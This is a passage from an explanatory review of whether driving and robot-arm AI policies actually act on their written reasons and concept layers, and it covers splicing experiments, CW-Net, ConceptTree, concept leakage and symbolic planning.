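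ORION's text was less accurate, however. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane, the text included invented objects in 50% to 72% of cases, compared with 17% to 21% for the two Alpamayo models. In a manual check of 126 ORION texts, 14% contained contradictions.

The researchers then spliced in different text in place of the model's own, keeping the images, the other inputs and the random numbers the same. Unlike the activation injections described earlier, this let the images still influence the movement. As a control, they spliced each model's own text back in. Alpamayo's path didn't change at all and ORION's changed by less than two millimetres, so larger changes must come from the new words.

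The test of ORION took a text the model had written when the car braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty street. The test measured how far ahead the model, given this text, planned for the car to be after three seconds.

| Text inserted into ORION | Average change in planned distance | Steps with a shorter plan |
|---|---|---|
| The text from the braking moment | −0.437 m | 81.9% |
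| The same words in random order | −0.429 m | 81.4% |
| The word "depicts" over and over | −0.846 m | 90.4% |

Shuffling the words destroyed the meaning but barely changed the effect, and one repeated word nearly doubled the effect. The original text had advised the car to keep its speed, not brake, because the road was clear.

Further runs with nine random seeds confirmed this. Texts about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, each with an order to stop, increased the planned distance by about 0.2 metres. When the model drove with the pedestrian warning inserted throughout, its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. Three copies of the word "depicts" increased the planned distance, while 150 copies reduced it by 3.7 metres.

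ORION's text affects its driving, but not through what the text means. The text and the path probably agree so often because both are responses to the same picture. A passenger who read "slowing for a pedestrian" could usually expect the car to slow, but the written reason would not have caused it to.

The same problem affects some evidence that seems to favour written reasons. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1. Its path deviated 5.3 times as much when its written reasons changed as when they didn't. This doesn't show that the change in reasons caused the larger deviation, because a disturbance strong enough to change the text may also be strong enough to change the path directly. A change in the text may still be a useful warning that the path has deviated.

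### Alpamayo responds to meaning

The same splice gave the opposite result for Alpamayo v1.5. Two tests on the empty street inserted one of three sentences at every step. The first recorded only the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds. The second let the model drive with the inserted sentence and compared the distance it had covered after 5.9 seconds.

| Inserted sentence | Change in planned distance | Change in distance driven |
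|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.08 m | +0.2 m |
| Stop for the pedestrian in the lane | −0.35 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for the stationary car in the lane | −0.39 m | −20.1 m |

All the planned distances and both drives with a stop sentence changed in the direction the sentence implied. The 0.2-metre change in the first row could be chance. On a second empty route, the model wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and kept getting stuck. It failed to finish in four attempts, but finished every time the researchers inserted the sentence about a clear road. The false text was therefore a cause of the failure here, and a passenger who read it would have learned why the car had stopped.

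This influence can also cause accidents. The researchers put an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted the sentence about a clear road. The car always stopped without the sentence, but with it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time when the obstacle was another car that filled the lane. Text seems able to override the picture when the obstacle is hard to see, but not when it is obvious.

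Alpamayo R1 responded much more weakly, with its planned distance changing by only four to seven centimetres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning used to bring v1.5's text and actions closer together. But they also describe v1.5 as having a stronger vision-language component and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

The researchers also warn that the sizes of these effects are probably upper bounds for Alpamayo. NVIDIA trained the model on recordings of real roads, which look different from CARLA's computer graphics. If the model gets less information from the simulated images, the text has more influence on its actions. The researchers still expect the direction of the effects to hold on real roads. This caveat doesn't apply to ORION, which was trained on CARLA scenes.

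### What happens on real roads

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested both Alpamayo models on real road footage, which removes this problem. They also tested ORION and a model called AutoVLA. For each scene, they changed the decision in the model's own text, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording:

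Δ = (shift after changing the meaning) − (shift after a paraphrase)

This subtraction matters because ORION's path shifts when its text is reworded without changing its meaning. Changing the meaning moved the paths much less than blanking the cameras did, across different benchmarks and designs. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect that is small by comparison could still matter to a pedestrian. For AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, the team also erased objects named in the texts, such as a vehicle, from the camera images and had the models write and plan again. The overall conclusion is that the reasons are only weakly connected to the driving. Together with the CARLA results, this suggests that Alpamayo v1.5 can act on its text but relies on it less when the images are familiar.

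The text may also be untrue. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) analysed 300 outputs of Alpamayo-R1 from 100 real driving scenes. It found that the stated reasons matched the scene only 42.5% of the time and that the texts missed 94 pedestrians. In 37.9% of the cases where the text announced a stop, the planned path continued.

The paper calls the 42.5% "reasoning fidelity", but a reason can be wrong about the scene and still be faithful to the decision. If a car brakes because its model wrongly detects an animal, text that cites the animal explains the decision accurately. The announced stops are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness because the text conflicts with the path. Some of these conflicts could come from timing, as with the Alpamayo models that crawled while their text still called for braking.

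### When only the text names the task

For robot arms, the evidence also depends on what else the policy can use. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO's goal suite, where only language identifies the task. The researchers replaced the object in each instruction with a wrong one, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, the policy wrote its trace from this faulty instruction. In the other, the researchers kept the faulty instruction but inserted the trace the policy writes when given the correct one.

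The correct trace raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with 600 attempts in each condition, and performance improved on all ten tasks. The pictures and the faulty instruction were the same in both conditions, so the trace must have made the difference. The success rate was still 38.0 points lower than in undisturbed runs, although the researchers had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15. The faulty instruction evidently still affected the arm even when the trace was correct.

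Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, left the instruction intact and changed only the trace of DeepThinkVLA, using the same 100 attempts each time:

| Trace given to the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| A correct one | 89% |
| One with the action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though a test of this size could have missed an effect of up to about ten points. The trace did influence the movements, since 19% to 27% of the altered action chunks had different gripper commands. But the gripper didn't come measurably closer to the target or stay further away, no matter which claim the researchers reversed.

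These results are compatible. The policy can do the task without the trace if the instruction and the picture already determine what to do. If the instruction is wrong, only the trace names the right object, and the arm partly follows it. The same model's explanation, "I am reaching for the stove because that is my plan", can therefore be faithful in one situation and not in another. A single test can't show whether a robot's explanations are faithful across all its tasks.

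### Checking the movement against the plan

The policy may not follow its own text, and one remedy is to add a checker. In SEAL, a method by Wu, Li and colleagues, the policy writes a plan such as "pick up the soup" and then samples up to ten different sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the final image for each sequence, GPT-4o compares that image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

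SEAL outperformed earlier methods by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar tasks. For example, a policy that had learned one task of putting objects A and B in a basket and another of putting in object C was tested on putting in A and C. On familiar tasks, the check improved success by 8%. With a different camera position and background, SEAL succeeded only 45% of the time, still more often than the alternatives.

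The method also gives the text an influence it might otherwise lack. If the plan named the butter, the checker would reject the sequences that end with the soup in the gripper. A record of these rejections would list alternatives that the system considered and turned down, which is part of what a VLA normally lacks. If the plan named the soup, the record would explain why the arm didn't take the cream cheese, but not why the plan named the soup or why the arm approached it from the left.

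All these experiments took place in simulation, where the checker can try out movements safely. A real robot would need a reliable model of the kitchen. The checker can also misjudge fine contact between gripper and object, and it can't help if none of the ten sequences is any good.

For cars, even comparing the model's reasons with its actions is difficult. *Drive the Thoughts* points out that a driving model's reasons often refer to the scene, while its path is only a list of positions. To compare "stop for the sign ahead" with such a path, the software first has to work out where the sign is.

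### Correcting the text as the model writes it

Karnik and colleagues intervene earlier. Their method, TRUST, uses a second model that looks at the picture and the unfinished trace, and predicts whether the finished trace will be correct. If the prediction falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words):

P_new(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · g(w))

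Here g(w) is the predicted log-odds of a correct trace if w comes next, and β sets how strongly the prediction counts. Suppose, for illustration, that Alpamayo would begin its sentence with "nudge" 90% of the time and "stop" 10% of the time, and that g is 0.2 higher for "stop". With β = 15, the setting used for driving, the weight of "stop" relative to "nudge" grows by a factor of e³, or about 20. Its probability becomes 2.0 / (0.9 + 2.0), or 69%. In one real scene, TRUST replaced a plan to nudge left around a nonexistent vehicle with "stop for the stop sign ahead".

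On Alpamayo 1.5, the share of traces that another AI model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. With a stricter second judge and a smaller sample, the share rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. The collision rate hardly changed across 888 simulated drives reconstructed from real recordings. It fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, a relative drop of 30.4%, in the 300 drives where the original model had strayed furthest from the human driver's path.

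Drives chosen because a model did poorly on them often go better on a second attempt, whatever one changes. The best check against this effect is the comparison with a rival method that wrote four traces and kept the one with the highest score. That method had the same advantage because it was tested on the same 300 drives, but its collision rate stayed at 15.3%. The comparison therefore supports TRUST, although it used 81% more computing time.

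It is less certain that the text caused the cars to brake. On the harder drives, TRUST increased the number of braking statements from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total drop in speed after them from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. The larger drop averages about four millimetres per second per statement. Many statements may have come when the car was already slow, but the totals alone are weak evidence that the statements caused the braking.

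More accurate text didn't improve DeepThinkVLA's performance. With TRUST, the accuracy of its claims about whether the gripper held an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate in 1,509 attempts on LIBERO-Plus went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Without TRUST, when the text mentioned grasping or releasing, the gripper's movement matched the text in only 9.0% of cases and was the opposite in 14.9%. In the remaining cases, the gripper hardly moved.

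This correction could harm a patient next to such an arm. The patient would read more accurate sentences about the scene and might trust them more, although the arm followed them only slightly more often, in 14.0% of cases. A monitor that checks whether the text is true can't replace a test of whether the robot acts on it.

### Training for consistent reasons

Foutter and colleagues tried to change the policy itself. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to classify each of their five pairs as consistent or inconsistent. The pairs range from the picture and the scene description to the justification and the path. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels. In a check on 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. On new examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent pairs equally,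 was 87%.

They then used reinforcement learning on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. The policy earned one reward for staying close to the human driver's path and another for writing text that Pinocchio rated as consistent. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | All five pairs consistent | Path error |
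|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for the path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reward for matching an expert's reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Reward for the path and Pinocchio's rating | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Training with Pinocchio's rating raised consistency by 18 points over rewarding the path alone, but increased the path error by about 4%. Consistency was only four points higher than with the reward for matching an expert. The policy trained with Pinocchio matched its path to its text better than the policy trained with the expert reward, but described the scene less well.

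Gemini supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and also judged these results, so part of the gain may reflect what Gemini labels as consistent. Because Pinocchio rewards consistency, a policy could earn the reward by writing text that fits a path it has already computed from the picture. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

In a more demanding test, Gemini added dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. A model passed if its text and its path both responded to the danger and were consistent with each other. The new policy passed in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the paper describes it as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene, a policy trained only on the path wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up.

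Nobody has yet reported a splice test, which inserts a different manoeuvre into the model's text, on the policy trained with Pinocchio. The test would show whether the training changed what controls the car or only made the text match the car's actions better.

### Reasoning that stays in training

If writing reasons improves a robot's performance, the benefit may come from training on the reasons rather than from using them when it acts. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on examples with reasoning traces but left the traces out at random, so that it could act with or without them. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, a policy that always wrote its reasons succeeded in 90.8% of attempts. The policy trained with omissions succeeded in 89.4% without writing anything, and was about three times as fast.

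Much of the benefit on these tasks therefore came from learning to produce the text, which probably taught the network to represent useful things such as object positions. Giving the policy extra meaningless tokens lowered its success by 3.8%, so more computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. Writing before acting still helped on a more varied set of tasks with a real robot. Without it, the arm more often took the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks are so uniform that the policy can absorb the reasoning completely.

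*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) applied the idea to 978,743 recorded robot movements. Its model, ERVLA, was trained on written reasons but normally acts without writing any. It succeeded in 86.9% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without the reasons. When a model had to write reasons before each action, more training data eventually lowered its scores because mistakes in the text carried over into the movements.

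Text describing the robot's next movement raised success by 4.1 points on another benchmark, while text stating the goal lowered it by 1.2 points. This is awkward for explanation, because a nurse is more likely to want to know the robot's goal than how its gripper will move.

By default, a robot like ERVLA doesn't write out reasons for its actions. Someone can turn on an option that makes it write a reasoning trace, but the trace then becomes part of the computation that produces the action. The trace therefore might not explain what the robot does when the option is off.

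### Reasoning that people can't read

Some developers replace the text altogether. Trinh and colleagues list predicted future images and hidden states as alternatives, and note that, of the three, a person can read or rewrite only the text. A predicted image may show the gripper on the white cup, but it doesn't show why the robot passed over the blue one.

Wu and colleagues (not the SEAL team) argue that language is too coarse for controlling a robot. A sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many action chunks and does little to determine the next one. Their model, whose LIBERO-PRO results came up earlier, plans with a small set of vectors that it never turns into words. On two real robots, it improved the success of individual subtasks by 40.4% and 26.3% over π0.5.

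The team calls this form of reasoning verifiable because, during training, a second copy of the model has to produce good movements from the same vectors. This tests whether another network can use the vectors. A person would need probes or named features to interpret them, and the interpretation would still be uncertain. An engineer could copy the vectors from one run into another and watch the arm, as with a spliced trace, but couldn't type in "the blue cup" to see whether the arm changes course.

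## Making the planner decide through named concepts

A network can plan with quantities that people named before training, instead of with vectors that nobody can read. If one of the quantities in a self-driving car's planner is "close to cyclist", an engineer can overwrite its value and see whether the car acts differently. The engineer doesn't have to search thousands of activations for that quantity, because the designers decided where it would be.

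### The concept layer

Researchers call the stage that holds these quantities a concept layer. The part of the network before it, g, computes the concept values c from the sensor data x. The part after it, f, computes the action a from those values alone:

c = g(x), a = f(c)

The second equation doesn't include x, so the picture can affect the action only through the concept values. In a VLA, by contrast, the action doesn't have to depend on the reasoning trace.

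Take a made-up car with two concepts, each between 0 and 1: c₁ for "approaching stopped vehicle" and c₂ for "close to cyclist". The car stops if

3c₁ + 2c₂ > 1.5

With c₁ at 0.7 and c₂ at 0.1, the total is 2.3, so the car stops. A passenger asks whether it stopped for the cyclist. Setting c₂ to 0 leaves 2.1, so the car would have stopped even without the cyclist. Setting c₁ to 0 instead leaves 0.2, so the car would have driven on without the stopped vehicle, as it would have for any c₁ below 0.43. Each answer takes one addition, as with the delivery robot's route costs.

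The sum doesn't explain why c₁ was 0.7. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that g is still a black box, and that there is no systematic way to check whether g learned the intended concept or something that merely tends to occur with it.

### How CW-Net wraps a planner

Researchers at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, put a concept layer into an existing planner and called the result the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026.

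A planner of this kind turns camera and laser data into an internal summary of the surroundings and then decides where to drive. Between these steps, CW-Net computes concept values from the summary, and the final stage uses them to score possible trajectories, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The concepts appear on a display at the same time as the car's planned path.

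The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also designed it to mimic the planner's driving decisions. The labels push each concept's value towards the meaning of its name, while mimicry pushes it towards whatever reproduces the driving, which can differ from that meaning.

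The concept layer seems to reduce driving quality only slightly. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) reports a difference of less than 1% from leading driving algorithms. Tomov works at Motional and is a senior author of the preprint, which used nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. The wrapped planner and the original could score similarly but make different decisions, because two planners can fail equally often in different places. CW-Net's explanations describe the wrapped planner, so they apply to the original only where the two agree.

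Tomov calls these explanations causally faithful because the final stage acts only on the concepts. This argument is based on the system's design, and an engineer can test it by changing a concept's value, much as researchers spliced new text into Alpamayo.

The argument doesn't cover everything in the preprint. For a case about the concept "close to another vehicle", Kenny and colleagues used a parallel variant, in which the concepts don't drive the decision. With h for the planner's internal summary, its structure is

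c = g(h), a = f(h)

These concept values are readings, like those of a probe. They may be accurate, but overwriting them does nothing to the car.

### The cone and the cyclist

The researchers ran CW-Net on a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver at the wheel. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there wasn't one. Tomov attributes this phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

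Removing the cone refuted the driver's explanation but did not reveal the real cause. The concept display suggested a possible cause that nobody looking at the road would have thought of: "There is a stopped vehicle ahead." No vehicle was stopped there, but if the wiring works as intended, that concept did lead to the car's decision. It also predicted the car's behavior better than the driver's explanation, which implied that the car would drive through once the cone was gone.

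The car also stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, which looked like good driving, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low. The Rundown explains that although the perception software had detected the cyclist, the experimental planner wasn't configured to use that information. The planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and an emergency braking system overrode them.

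CW-Net didn't explain this stop, because the braking system is outside the planner and no concept in the layer represents it. It did show the driver that the car's behaviour didn't match the planner's concepts, and the driver became more careful before later analysis found the cause. Only someone who could see the cyclist could notice the mismatch, because the same low value would have been correct on an empty street.

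Both cases come from an earlier, experimental planner that Tomov describes as having notable gaps. They are good evidence that a concept display can help people find faults, but they are little help in estimating how often it would do so in a car with fewer faults.

### Whether people predicted the car better

The published work also includes online studies of how well people could predict the car's behaviour. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, with 99 people who had passed attention checks, compared the concept display with information about speed and steering. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do. In the study of 99 people, the improvement extended to surprising events.

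It is less clear that the labels helped because they were faithful. Speed and steering data show a viewer what the car is doing, while "approaching stopped vehicle" also draws attention to a reason it might brake. A plausible label unrelated to the planner might also have helped, and testing that would require a group who saw such labels. Moreover, a human drove the car when the researchers recorded the public-road scenes for the 99-person study, so the displayed concepts didn't control the car in those recordings. The cyclist case is better evidence for faithfulness, because a merely plausible display would have named the cyclist.

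The project's own page, cited by The Rundown, describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited number of scenarios. Nobody has shown that it reduces crashes. Drivers also have to watch the road, and the page says they needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. It warns that a production version must not distract them. An earlier study of drivers, *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), found a similar problem. Participants trusted the car most when the explanations helped them understand the situation, but these explanations also came with a higher mental workload.

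### Wrong concepts and missing ones

Concept values can be wrong, and the preprint reports weak precision for CW-Net's concepts. Precision is the share of positive classifications that are correct, and it tends to be low for rare events even when the classifier is fairly good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scenes contain a nearby cyclist. A classifier that catches 90 of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other scenes produces 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so its precision is 15%.

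An engineer can still use a false "close to cyclist" label to understand why the car braked, but a passenger who takes the display as a description of the road would be wrong about the cyclist most of the time.

The concept list also limits what an explanation can contain. If the list doesn't include animals, the display can't show "deer ahead". Either the car doesn't respond to the deer, or information about the deer reaches the final stage through the value of another concept.

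### Leakage

Researchers call that leakage. Suppose the made-up car's g outputs 0.10 for "close to cyclist" on an empty road and 0.20 on a road with a deer. Both values are low, so the display correctly shows no cyclist. But if f stops the car whenever the value exceeds 0.15, the car stops for the deer, and a passenger can't find out why.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, task leakage, by the inequality

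I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

C is the true label of a concept, Ĉ is the value the network computes for it, and Y is the decision. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If there is never a cyclist and a deer stands on the road half the time, the true label doesn't help predict whether to stop, so I(C; Y) is 0. Knowing the computed value removes all uncertainty about the decision, so I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit.

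Leakage makes overwriting a concept dangerous. An engineer who knows that there is no cyclist might correct the cyclist value from 0.20 to 0. This would also erase the information that f needed to avoid the deer, and the car would drive into it.

Even accurate concepts can leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in its value for "young" because this helps it classify people as male. Leakage needn't harm performance, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. Some models barely need their concept list. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) removed up to 90% of the labelled concepts from models that represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and their accuracy at recognising birds stayed essentially the same.

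One remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before f uses it, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses. In the example, 0.10 and 0.20 both become 0, which closes the leak. The car then no longer responds to deer, so a driving score would drop. The developers could tell from the drop that their list of concepts was incomplete, and they would have to add one for animals.

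CW-Net's concepts also take graded values, since drivers saw probabilities, so the architecture alone doesn't rule out leakage. This makes the small difference in driving performance harder to interpret. The chosen concepts may cover nearly everything the planner needs, or their values may carry more information than their names suggest.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that could help separate these possibilities. The test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that "close to cyclist" no longer relates to cyclists, and then retrain the model. If the model still performs well, it doesn't depend on the concepts' meaning. If a wrapped planner drove equally well after such training, its explanations would look faithful but have no content.

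### Paths around the concepts

Information can also bypass a concept layer entirely. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), robots playing a team game against each other decide through concepts, but an extra path r carries other information from the sensors:

a = f(c + r(x))

The researchers could overwrite c and correct some errors that arose when they moved the policies from simulation to real robots. They couldn't overwrite r(x), so any error there persisted.

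A design can lose its bottleneck without any extra path. If g and f are both plain matrix multiplications, G and F, then

a = F(Gx) = (FG)x

and one matrix does the same job. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds this flaw in several recent models for images, and fixes it by making g non-linear.

Tomov reports that only the concepts reach the final decision in CW-Net's main design. But the final stage can only choose among the trajectories it receives. If none of them passes the cyclist at a safe distance, the planner can't choose one that does, whatever the concept values are, and the concepts can't explain why it was missing. This problem occurred in a fourth road case, which Kenny and colleagues dropped because the fault lay in the software that generates the trajectories. That software and the emergency brake can both determine the car's movement without appearing in the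 explanation.

### Concepts taken from a trained network

Choosing concepts in advance risks leaving out some that the network needs. De Santis and colleagues therefore took the concepts from a trained network. A sparse autoencoder found recurring patterns in the network's activations, and GPT-4.1 named each pattern after seeing ten images that activated it strongly and ten that didn't. Because the names might be wrong, GPT-4.1 then marked each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, and the researchers trained a new concept layer on these labels. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept.

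A final linear stage classifies the image from the concept values. The researchers limited it so that, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of a decision. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes this as allowing only five concepts per prediction, which is slightly stricter than the actual limit.

| Images | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy with about five concepts per decision |
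|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| Everyday photographs | 76.2% | 72.2% |

This was more accurate than earlier concept models under the same limit. The explanations also helped trace errors. In one case, the model mistook a skin lesion for a common cancer because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that weren't there. Setting this concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis.

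De Santis and colleagues checked for leakage by using random words as concepts. On bird pictures, real concepts did better than random words when three to five concepts accounted for a decision, but random words did about as well when there were ten or more. A short explanation therefore leaves less room for hidden information. It doesn't eliminate leakage, since models built on random words still scored far above chance.

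These experiments used still pictures, not robots. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) comes closer by studying a driving model. It decomposes the model's activations into sparse concepts and links them to the scores of individual candidate trajectories. Changing concepts associated with errors made the model better at avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and staying on the drivable area. This is good evidence that the concepts affect the driving, but the method doesn't force every decision to go through them.

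### Robot arms

The planner in CW-Net chooses a path for a car without being given instructions such as "pick up the plate", so it is not a VLA. Tomov says drones and robotic surgery need similar explanations, and hopes that CW-Net is a step towards them. For robot arms, the closest tested example is the system in *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which chooses among ready-made skills such as "open the microwave" while separate controllers move the arm.

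A language model proposes concepts for each task, such as "bread inside microwave", and people review the list. GPT-5.1 then labels recorded images with these concepts, and a small network learns to compute each concept's value. A decision tree chooses the skill by comparing one concept value at a time with a threshold. The explanation is the path through the tree, which has at most seven comparisons.

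The researchers measured how much of a real task each method got through before it first chose a wrong skill:

| Method | Sorting fruit and snacks | Heating bread | Preparing cola | Brewing coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model asked directly | 43% | 68% | 20% | 5% |
| Same concepts with a linear final stage | 100% | 80% | 87% | 18% |
| ConceptTree | 95% | 85% | 95% | 37% |

All three methods in the table had information from the previous step as well as the current one. Without the previous step's information, ConceptTree's score for heating bread fell from 85% to 36%, because one picture often can't show which steps the robot has already completed. An explanation from this system may therefore have to mention what was true at the previous step. The scores measure the choice of skill, not how well the arm carried it out.

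In one example, the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree selected opening the door instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just under the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the researchers set the value to 1, the tree selected closing the door, so they had found the error and tested the correction without retraining anything. An explanation has to include the threshold as well as the value, because most people would read 0.555 as "probably inside", but in the tree it counted as "not inside".

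Training rewarded concept values for helping to predict the right skill as well as for matching the labels. Removing the prediction reward lowered performance moderately. However, this reward can encourage leakage, and decisions can use the leaked information through a threshold on a graded value. Wen and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including unreliable labels for subtle visual states and the need to fix the concepts and skills in advance.

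*HiMaCon* (2025) is a manipulation policy that predicts concepts alongside its movements rather than before them. Nobody appears to have tested a strict concept layer on a VLA. Concepts such as "cup visible" and "gripper open" don't specify the hundreds of numbers in an action chunk, so CW-Net and ConceptTree use concepts to choose among options that other software supplies. A VLA could also supply options if it sampled several action chunks with different noise and a concept layer chose between them. The patient could then find out why the arm took the white cup, provided that the samples included a movement towards the blue cup and someone had put "blue cup within reach" on the list of concepts.

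## Symbolic plans, programs and modular robots

A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions using written rules about when each action applies and what it changes. Conditions such as "blue cup within reach", which can also help a network choose among ready-made movements, determine the planner's whole sequence. The software can then also explain why a later step depends on an earlier one.

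### Seven moves with three blocks

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is a convenient example because researchers have also tried it with a VLA. Three blocks of different sizes stand in a tower on the leftmost of three platforms, with the largest at the bottom. A robot must rebuild the tower on the rightmost platform, moving only one block at a time and never putting a block on a smaller one.

The planner needs a single operator, which is a general description of an action:

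move(b, x, y): take block b from x and put it on y

Preconditions: b is on x, nothing is on b, nothing is on y, and y is a platform or a block larger than b

Effects: b is on y, and nothing is on x

Engineers usually write such rules in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The planner starts from the facts about the scene and looks for a chain of moves that reaches the goal, with every precondition true when its move comes up. If block 1 is the smallest, the shortest chain is

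1 → right, 2 → middle, 1 → middle, 3 → right, 1 → left, 2 → right, 1 → right

Some questions can be answered without further computation. The robot didn't start with block 3 because block 2 was on top of it, which violates a precondition. The third move takes block 1 off the right platform, even though the block has to end up there, because the fourth move requires that platform to be empty.

Other questions concern a choice between two legal moves. Someone might ask why block 1 went to the right platform first and not to the middle. To answer, the software carries out the other move on its list of facts, plans again from there and compares the totals. The new plan begins

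1 → middle, 1 → right, 2 → middle, ...

and takes 8 moves instead of 7. It also shows where the extra move comes from. Block 2 needs the middle platform, so block 1 would have to leave it again. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, cite a published method that explains robots' task plans in this way, by generating a contrastive plan. The comparison of two routes for the delivery robot followed the same logic, with metres and penalties in place of moves.

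With four blocks, the answer is reversed. The shortest plan takes 15 moves and starts by putting block 1 in the middle. Putting it on the right first takes 16.

The quality of the comparison depends on the planner. Many planners stop at the first plan that works, so the forced alternative can be shorter than the original. The correct explanation is then that the robot had no good reason for its choice. If the vision software overlooks a block, the explanation will contain the same error.

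### A planner against π0

In *The Price Is Not Right*, a paper for the robotics conference ICRA, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) used this puzzle with a simulated arm to compare π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with a planner that used learned movement skills. Both systems received the same two camera views and the state of the arm.

The planner-based system learned its rules and skills from 50 demonstrations of picking up a block and putting it down, none of which showed a complete game. When it plays, an object detector estimates where the blocks are, a classical planner computes the moves, and diffusion policies carry them out. A diffusion policy is a generative network that turns noise into movement, much as flow matching does.

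The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 300 episodes, half of them complete three-block games and half starting from random legal arrangements. One version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received each step of an optimal plan in words, such as "Pick the blue block".

| | Planner with learned skills | π0, single command | π0, told each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
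| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block episode | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

Fine-tuning π0 on the single command took about 80 times as much energy as training the other system, and running it took almost 10 times as much. These figures exclude the energy Physical Intelligence originally used to train π0.

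### How much the planner contributed

It would be easy to conclude that π0 lost because it can't plan. The results for single moves suggest a different reason. A three-block game takes seven moves, and if each succeeds 87% of the time, all seven succeed with a probability of

0.87⁷ ≈ 0.38

For the planner-based system, the same calculation gives 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93, and both results are close to the measured 34% and 95%. The calculation is rough, because π0's failures clustered early in the game, but more reliable grasping and placing could account for most of the gap. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements rather than a wrong order of moves. The version of π0 that received a perfect plan did even worse than the version without one.

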